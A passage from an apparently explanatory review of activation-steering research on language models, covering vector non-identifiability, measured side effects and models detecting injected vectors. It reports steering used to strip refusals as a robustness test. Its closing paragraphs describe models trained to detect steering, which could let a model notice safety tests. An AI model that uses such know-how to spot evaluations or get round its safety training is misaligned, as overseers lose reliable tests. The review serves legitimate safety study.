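Some vectors also pass Luo and colleagues' strictest test, which combines several controls. A vector for continuing English text in French passed in both models, and one for detoxifying text passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. A slight violation of the statistical assumptions would overturn these passes. Still, a concrete target, such as the output language, again does better than an abstract one.

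### Different vectors, same behaviour

Even a vector that passes every behavioural test may not be *the* direction for its concept, because other vectors could produce the same behaviour. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a short argument for this. For small pushes, steering changes the model's final scores for each token by approximately

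$$\Delta o \approx \alpha J v$$

where the matrix $J$ describes how sensitive the scores are to each number in the activation. If some vector $v_0$ has no effect, so that $J v_0 = 0$, then

$$J(v + v_0) = Jv + Jv_0 = Jv$$

Adding any multiple of $v_0$ to the steering vector gives a new vector with the same effect. For example, if the output depends only on the first of two numbers, then $(1, 0)$, $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -5)$ all steer identically, even though $(1, -5)$ is 79° away from $(1, 0)$. The subspace illusion described earlier is possible for the same reason.

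The argument is sound if such a $v_0$ exists, but the evidence that it does is weaker. $J$ has a row for every token in the vocabulary, so it has far more rows than columns, and it changes with the prompt. There may therefore be no vector that has exactly zero effect on every prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that about 94% of the dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B are inert, but they measure how activations vary over 200 prompts, not how the output responds. Activations from 200 prompts can vary in at most 200 of 4,096 dimensions, so at least 95% would look inert even if the model used them.

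Their experiments support a looser claim. They built vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness in two small models, then added a random perpendicular vector to each one. Classifiers gave the resulting texts nearly the same trait scores as before. But a perpendicular vector as long as the steering vector changed the model's token scores 54% to 105% as much as the steering vector did. The original and combined vectors therefore affected the trait similarly but differed in other respects, which matters for side effects.

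They also compared the difference in means with a PCA vector for each trait. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the two vectors produced similar trait scores. The sentiment pair, at −0.54, is suspicious because vectors that point in largely opposite directions should have opposite effects. The simplest explanation may be that neither vector had much effect on sentiment at the strength used.

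The results of Luo and colleagues support the same conclusion through a safer argument. The squares of the cosines between a given direction and any set of mutually perpendicular vectors can't add up to more than 1. Since $0.30^2 = 0.09$, at most 11 of those vectors can have a cosine of 0.30 with that direction. If every direction at that angle to the truth vector had 73% of its effect, there could be 11 mutually perpendicular vectors that each produced most of the same effect.

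Showing that a vector makes a model more honest is not enough to show that the vector is where the model represents honesty. That requires other evidence, for instance that the model's activations move along the vector when it reads or writes about honesty, and that blocking the vector impairs the model's honesty in particular. Steering is no less useful without this evidence to someone who only wants to change a model's behaviour.

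### One vector, several behaviours

Hewitt's experiments, described earlier, show another way the link between vectors and concepts can fail. In Olah's version of the linear representation hypothesis, scaling a vector changes the intensity of its concept, and adding vectors combines their concepts. The experiments contradict both properties, since one direction steers to a different task at each of four strengths, and the sum of two vectors steers to an unrelated task.

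Ordinary neurons are enough to make this possible. Suppose a steering vector has length $x$ and three neurons in a later layer combine to give

$$b(x) = \max(0, x - 1) - 2\max(0, x - 2) + \max(0, x - 3)$$

This equals 1 when $x$ is 2, and 0 when $x$ is 1, 3 or 4. A few such groups, tuned to different lengths, would let one direction trigger a different behaviour at each length. A neuron that computes $\max(0, x + y - 1.5)$ stays off when only one of two vectors is present at strength 1 and turns on when both are. Gradient descent has a lot of freedom to find a direction along which a model's existing neurons happen to act like this, because a vector has thousands of numbers to adjust.

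The objection that learned vectors are artificial seems strongest here, because Hewitt searched for strange vectors. On this view, those vectors are like optical illusions, which reveal something about the eye but are no reason to distrust ordinary sight.

Hewitt responds by asking critics for a definition of naturalness that excludes his counterexamples, and he accepts that one may exist. He also concedes that his experiments don't rule out some directions being truly linear. He criticizes the habit of relying on linearity without testing it.

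Under one possible definition, a push is natural if it moves activations to places they reach on ordinary text. This would probably favour a difference in means at moderate strength. But strong enough steering with any vector would not count as natural, because it takes activations outside their usual range. Naturalness would then be a property of a vector at a particular strength, which is close to Hewitt's point.

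There is some evidence that ordinary vectors behave better than Hewitt's specially constructed ones. When Luo and colleagues added the truth vector to Qwen3-14B, the score rose by 4.2, and when they subtracted it, the score fell by 3.9, much as a linear account predicts. Combining vectors looks less dependable. Hewitt cites two studies in which steering towards several concepts at once was hard to do robustly, even without specially constructed vectors. This is a particular concern for morality, since a general moral vector is often a sum of separate vectors for care, fairness and other moral concepts. Researchers who have tested each vector alone still have to test the sum, at the strength they will use for steering.

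## What else changes when a concept is amplified?

A steering vector that amplifies the right concept can also change other things about a model. Steering towards honesty, for example, might also make its answers longer, less fluent or more political. For years researchers checked for a few such side effects after steering. By 2026 they had measured side effects on a much larger scale and could predict some before steering.

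### How a push spreads

Some side effects follow from geometry. As in the pentagon example, a push along one direction also causes movement along any direction that overlaps with it. This movement is proportional to the strength of the push, and anyone who knows both directions can calculate it.

Later layers then transform the added vector. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) added vectors for 18 concepts, one at a time, at layer 28 of a version of Gemma 2 9B that they had fine-tuned to report such injections. They then compared the activations with those from an unsteered run. At layer 28, the differences had a cosine of about 0.2 with one common direction, and by the last layer this had risen to about 0.75. Vectors that began far apart therefore changed the final activations in similar ways, which a comparison of the original vectors would not have shown.

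Large pushes can also take activations outside their usual range. Suppose a neuron computes $\max(0, x - 3)$, where $x$ is the activation's projection onto some direction. On ordinary text, $x$ stays between 0 and 2, so the neuron never fires. Adding 1 to $x$ doesn't change that, but adding 4 makes the neuron fire on every token. Training never shaped what the neuron contributes when it fires, and a test with small pushes would miss this effect.

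### Sixty-seven behaviours in three models

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering for one behaviour affects many others. They studied 67 behaviours, including thoroughness, empathy, initiative, use of analogies and detection of harmful intent, in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B.

Each vector was the difference between the model's mean activations on prompts that express a behaviour and on prompts that suppress it. The researchers added it at every token in one middle layer. They used 96 prompts of six kinds, from vague requests such as "Book me a flight" to complaints from furious customers. The prompts were varied because some changes, such as a change in empathy, are hard to see in a coding task. For each vector, the model answered every prompt four times at each of five strengths, which produced about 128,000 answers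 per model. Another language model scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

The side effect of steering for behaviour $i$ on behaviour $j$ is

$$\Delta_{ij} = w_i\, M_{ij}$$

where $M_{ij}$ is the average slope of $j$'s score against the steering coefficient, and $w_i$ is the width of the range of coefficients that leave the text readable. If a score rises by 5 points per unit and the coefficient can run from −0.06 to 0.06, the side effect is $0.12 \times 5 = 0.6$ points. This covers the whole range from strongest subtraction to strongest addition, so someone who only adds the vector should expect about half of it.

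Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, which is about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median size was only 0.20 to 0.25 points, but random vectors changed scores by about 0.007. Some of the largest effects in Gemma-3-4B were:

| Steering for | Also changed | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Clear explanation of policies | Initiative | +1.09 |
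| Resolving the user's problem | Giving examples | +1.04 |
| Minimal answers | Giving examples | −0.92 |
| Security hardening | Initiative | +0.92 |
| Use of analogies | Simplicity for novices | +0.89 |
| Clear explanation of policies | Punchy writing | −0.89 |

Some of these changes are unsurprising, since a minimal answer has no room for examples. Steering towards more secure code makes a model show more initiative, which would be harder to guess.

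A single pattern accounts for about 64% of the variation in side effects, ranging from terse answers to ones in which the model explains more, gives more examples and takes more initiative. In unsteered answers, the main pattern accounted for only 9% to 10% of the variation, so steering itself seems to produce this trade-off. Length explained at most 19% of the side effects, so the pattern is more than a difference in length. A morality vector could easily have the same side effect, and a judge might then mistake a fuller explanation for better moral reasoning.

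About half of the significant side effects hardly changed when Ong and colleagues removed the main pattern. Some pairs of concepts had opposite effects on each other. In Gemma-3-4B, steering for thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering for disclosure of uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had opposite signs.

### Similar vectors are a poor guide

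Researchers often check a new vector's safety by computing its cosine with vectors for behaviours they want to protect. They take a cosine near zero to mean that the new vector won't affect those behaviours. Ong and colleagues found that cosine explained 6% of the variation in side effects in Gemma-3-4B, 1% in Gemma-3-12B and 19% in Qwen2.5-7B. Several refined versions of the measure explained at most 23%, even when the researchers chose the best version for each model after seeing the results.

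The researchers emphasise asymmetry as the reason cosines don't predict side effects well. The cosine of A with B equals the cosine of B with A, so it can't predict that steering for A raises B while steering for B lowers A. But only a minority of pairs have such opposite effects. A bigger reason may be that some behaviours change more easily than others, which a cosine doesn't measure. The behaviour the researchers measured explained 34% to 49% of the variation in the size of side effects, compared with 5% to 15% for the behaviour they steered.

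Researchers disagree about whether a steering vector's overlap with the refusal direction predicts its effect on safety training. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, found that ordinary steering vectors can weaken or strengthen a model's safety training, which they attribute to this overlap. Ong and colleagues found that a vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction did not usefully predict its effect on refusal. The two studies used different models and tests, so both findings may be correct for the cases they covered. But a researcher who finds a low cosine similarity still has to test whether the steered model is safe.

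### Forecasting a side effect before steering

Ong and colleagues' own forecast takes account of what later layers do to the push. It needs only answers from the unsteered model, between 1,288 and 2,039 of them. A linear regression learns a matrix $W$ that predicts the activation four or five layers later from the activation at the steered layer. A probe $r_j$ learns to read the score for behaviour $j$ from that later activation. The forecast is

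$$\hat M_{ij} = (W v_i) \cdot r_j$$

where $v_i$ is the steering vector.

Suppose the vector for thoroughness is $(1, 0)$, the vector for disclosure of uncertainty is $(0, 1)$, and each behaviour's probe is the same as its vector. The cosine is 0, so the usual check predicts no side effects. Now suppose the layers in between turn $(1, 0)$ into $(1, 0.5)$ and $(0, 1)$ into $(-0.5, 1)$. Steering for thoroughness then raises the disclosure reading by 0.5, while steering for disclosure lowers the thoroughness reading by 0.5, an asymmetry that a cosine can't express.

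The researchers tested the method on behaviours whose side effects were not in the data used to fit it. Among the 10% of side effects it predicted to be largest, it got the sign right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. For a newly steered behaviour, the correlation between predicted and measured rankings was 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for the cosine. Because of measurement noise, even a perfect forecast would only reach a correlation of 0.83 to 0.91.

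So researchers can use the method to choose what to test first, but they still have to run the tests. The method is worse at predicting how large a change will be. Knowing which behaviours change easily in general works better for that, though researchers learn this only by steering. Ong and colleagues also left out behaviours that their probes read poorly, which reduced the number of behaviours from 67 to between 37 and 46. Most of the remaining error seems to come from the probes too, because using the real change in activations instead of the predicted one improved the predictions only a little. This is a serious limit for morality, because moral probes can transfer badly from one kind of text to another.

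The judge model's scores may be unreliable. Without seeing them, one of the researchers corrected and approved ratings that a language model had drafted for 15 important behaviours. The judge's ranking met the preset standard for agreement with these ratings on only four of the 15. A second judge model agreed closely with the first, but both could be making the same mistakes.

### Side effects on moral and political judgement

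Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, looked specifically at behaviours that matter for safety. Their benchmark first appeared in 2025 under the name SteeringControl. They steered three models, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, using five methods. The aim was to reduce bias, to reduce hallucination (claims that contradict or go beyond what the model has to go on), or to remove refusals as a test of how robust they are. Then they measured changes in everything else, across 18 datasets. They summarise the side effects as

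$$E = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n}\big(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\big)^2}$$

where $y_d$ is the score on dataset $d$ before steering. If three scores stay the same and a fourth falls by 20 points, $E$ is 10, so a moderate value can hide one large change.

Side effects on reasoning were small, averaging less than 2 points. They were much larger for moral and political judgement and for social behaviours such as flattering users or claiming human traits, averaging more than 10 points in Llama-3.1-8B and about 5 in the other two models. The worst deterioration in a social behaviour was 76%. Removing refusals lowered accuracy on everyday moral questions by up to 26%, although the effect was negligible in Qwen-2.5-7B.

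Steering models against hallucination, so that they stick to their source text, also changed their political answers, a side effect few people would think to check for. Gemma-2-2B's answers moved to the left and Llama-3.1-8B's to the right. The largest shifts across the models were 28% to the left and 25% to the right.

These results make it less reassuring that general test scores held up in some moral steering experiments. Such tests mostly measure knowledge and reasoning, where Siu and colleagues found the smallest side effects. A morality vector could leave a model's MMLU score unchanged and still make it flatter users more.

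Siu and colleagues hypothesize that superposition causes these side effects, but their experiments don't test this. The same intervention had different side effects in different models, so finding few in one model is only weak evidence that another will have few.

### Fluency, relevance and knowledge

In 2024, Anthropic found a moderate range of feature steering strengths at which a model lost little ability. More recent measurements suggest that this range differs for each vector and each model. Ong and colleagues counted a strength as usable if it raised perplexity by at most 20% and didn't make the text repetitive. In Gemma-3-4B, the largest usable coefficient ranged from 0.008 to 0.06, depending on the behaviour. In Qwen2.5-7B it ranged from 0.3 to 0.8, even though the researchers had scaled the coefficients to allow for differences between layers.

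Steering also has a cost at strengths that people would actually use. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods on AxBench's kind of task, setting each method to the strength with the best overall score in English. The figures below are for Gemma-2-2B, with each quality rated from 0 to 2:

| Method | Concept gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost | Fluency lost in other languages |
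|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Imitating a prompt, strength set per token | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| RePS | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.58 |

Steering with the difference in means, which most moral steering experiments use, reduced fluency almost as much as it strengthened the concept. In Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, it strengthened the concept as much as in English but reduced fluency more than twice as much.

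Yang and colleagues then averaged eleven kinds of side effect, including losses in knowledge, mathematics, safety and truthfulness. Any steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also caused more side effects. This weakens the claim that the best steering methods have overtaken prompting, because that claim rests on AxBench scores, which count only the concept, relevance and fluency. The average weights all eleven side effects equally, though, so someone who cares mostly about one of them might choose a different method.

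Weak steering sometimes improved other scores, and steering in the opposite direction removed or reversed the improvement. Overlap between concepts explains this better than general disruption of the model, which should do similar harm in both directions.

*What Can We Actually Steer?* (Bas and Novak, 2025), an earlier comparison, found even larger losses. Across 50 behaviours, coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. Relevance was 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 with two kinds of prompt. Steering did as well as prompting at bringing out personality traits, but much worse at imitating public figures, which requires knowledge. Similarly, a moral vector may change a model's disposition without supplying the facts needed to judge a hard case.

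### Choosing the least disruptive change

Many different changes to an activation give it the same cosine with a concept direction, so a researcher can look for the one that disturbs other concepts least. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, do this with a method called COAST. If an activation moves from $h$ to $x$, the reading for another concept with direction $f$ changes by $f \cdot (x - h)$. Squaring this and averaging over the other concepts gives the quantity to minimise:

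$$\min_x\; (x - h)^\top \Sigma\, (x - h) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x \rVert = \lVert h \rVert = 1, \quad d \cdot x = c$$

Here $d$ is the direction of the target concept and $c$ is the target cosine. The matrix $\Sigma$ sets the penalty for moving in each direction. Ideally it would be the average of $ff^\top$ over all other concepts, but nobody has a full list of them. COAST instead uses the average of $hh^\top$ over ordinary text, which puts a large penalty on moving along directions that the model uses a lot.

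For example, take $d = (1, 0, 0)$, an activation $h = (0, 0.6, 0.8)$ and a target cosine of 0.6. Suppose a squared change in the second number counts nine times as much as one in the third. Plain rotation towards $d$ shrinks the last two numbers by the same factor and gives $(0.6, 0.48, 0.64)$. The weighted sum of squared changes in those two numbers is $9 \times 0.12^2 + 0.16^2 = 0.155$. COAST changes the second number less and the third more, giving about $(0.6, 0.57, 0.56)$, which reduces the sum to 0.065.

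When COAST penalizes changes in every direction equally, it reduces to plain rotation. The two methods performed almost identically across four models, differing by less than 0.4 percentage points in average accuracy on a set of general tests and by about 2 points at most in steering success. COAST did much better than adding a vector, with up to 20% higher accuracy at the same success rate, but most of this advantage probably comes from keeping the activation's length fixed. This result is hard to reconcile with the finding that adding did less damage than rotating at large angles, although that finding compared the methods at the same angle rather than the same success rate.

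COAST makes the model 0.9% to 4% slower than without steering. It also needs a sample of ordinary text and, for each steered layer, a matrix with 16.8 million entries if activations have 4,096 numbers.

The choice of $\Sigma$ has a less obvious drawback. It gives little weight to concepts that matter a great deal but rarely appear in ordinary text, such as the refusal of a dangerous request, so COAST may disrupt them to protect common ones. Nguyen and colleagues allow for weights that protect chosen concepts, but the researcher must then know the directions of those concepts.

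### Steering only where the text calls for it

Another remedy is to leave most of the text alone. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, use a probe at each layer to set the strength for each token. When the underlying method adds a vector, this gives

$$h' = h + g(h)\,\lambda v$$

where $\lambda$ is the maximum strength and $g(h)$ is the probability, according to a logistic probe, that the text is of the unwanted kind. With $\lambda = 2$, a token that the probe rates at 0.9 gets a push of $1.8v$, and one that it rates at 0.05 gets only $0.1v$.

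For toxicity, they trained the probes on 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences. They then chose the strength that reduced toxicity most while keeping perplexity within 5% and MMLU accuracy within 3% of the original model's. In Qwen2.5-7B, a fixed push reduced toxicity from 29.4% to 14.2%, and the adjustable push reduced it to 9.8%. Both lowered MMLU accuracy by about the same amount, from 74.2% to 73.1% with the fixed push and 73.0% with the adjustable one.

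In one demonstration, the researchers steered a model away from the subject of bananas and gave it the opening of a story about an old man in a forest. With a fixed push, the model continued with a passage about computer code, while with the adjustable push it continued the story, even at twice the maximum strength. But when the prompt was about a monkey eating bananas, one adjustable version avoided the fruit by writing nonsense about a file. So the probe limits which prompts steering can damage, but on those prompts the damage can be as bad as with a fixed push.

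The method needs a second set of examples showing what it should leave unchanged, and it works only as well as its probes. Siu and colleagues found the same weakness in a simpler version, which turns steering on when a prompt resembles a set of reference examples. This reduced side effects when the target was refusal, but it worked poorly for bias because the test questions looked so much like ordinary requests that steering came on when it shouldn't have. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering against hallucination made the model more biased and less accurate on moral questions even with the switch.

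Morality looks closer to bias than to toxicity here, because a request for help with a redundancy letter or a will may raise a moral problem without containing any alarming words.

### Can a model tell that someone has steered it?

Some models can report that a researcher has added a vector to their activations. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes experiments with vectors for 500 concepts, such as bread and justice. Researchers told Gemma3-27B that they might have injected a thought and asked whether it detected one. The model never reported an injected thought when no vector had been added. When one had, it reported an injection 66% of the time on average for roughly half of the concepts and 9% of the time for the others.

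Naming the injected concept is less surprising than reporting that there was an injection, because adding a "bread" vector makes the word "bread" more likely. The model can report an injection reliably only if its answer depends on whether the activations are unusual for the text. The base model couldn't do this. It said yes 42% of the time without an injection and about as often with one. In OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers have released versions from several stages of training, the ability appeared only after training on pairs of better and worse answers.

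Two results count against the simplest form of the sceptical explanation that some vectors just push a model towards saying yes. If one "yes" direction were responsible, swapping the vectors' components along it should turn successes into failures. Swapping the components along the most likely candidate reduced detection from 66% to 39%, but swapping everything except those components also reduced it, to 44%. And if subtracting one concept from another pushes towards yes, subtracting them in the opposite order should push towards no. Yet for 23% of the pairs of easily detected concepts, both differences produced a report.

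These results don't settle what the reports show. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, some features respond to the injection and suppress others that normally make the model answer no. One could describe this as the model noticing an anomaly or as the injection disrupting its usual denial. Either way, the report carries information about the activations, but it is far from evidence of anything like human self-awareness, particularly as the model did worse when the prompt didn't mention injections.

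A model that rarely reports injected concepts may still register them. At a weaker injection strength, Gemma3-27B reported 10.8% of injections. After the researchers removed its refusal direction, it reported 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. Training to deny having thoughts may have kept the model from reporting some injections it could otherwise have reported.

Training models directly to detect injections raises the detection rate further. Fonseca Rivera and Africa started with seven models that detected at most 8% of injections. After fine-tuning, the best one detected 95.5% of injections of new concepts, with no false alarms. But the models had learned to recognise a family of directions, not steering in general. Gemma 2 9B detected 91% of vectors from logistic probes, which resemble the difference-in-means vectors it trained on, but only 1% of vectors from PCA, which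 don't. The training also cut this model's accuracy on MMLU from 73.9% to 51.1%.

Detecting a vector didn't help the models resist it. When the researchers steered five of the trained models towards wrong answers to factual questions, the steering succeeded 4 to 25 percentage points more often than in the original models, partly because strong steering made the original models incoherent. At the highest strength, 55% of the answers from the original Qwen 2.5 32B made no sense, while the trained version stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer more often.

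Detection of steering could still matter for safety tests, where researchers usually assume that the model can't detect it. A vector added to make a model less aware of being tested could itself become a sign of a test.
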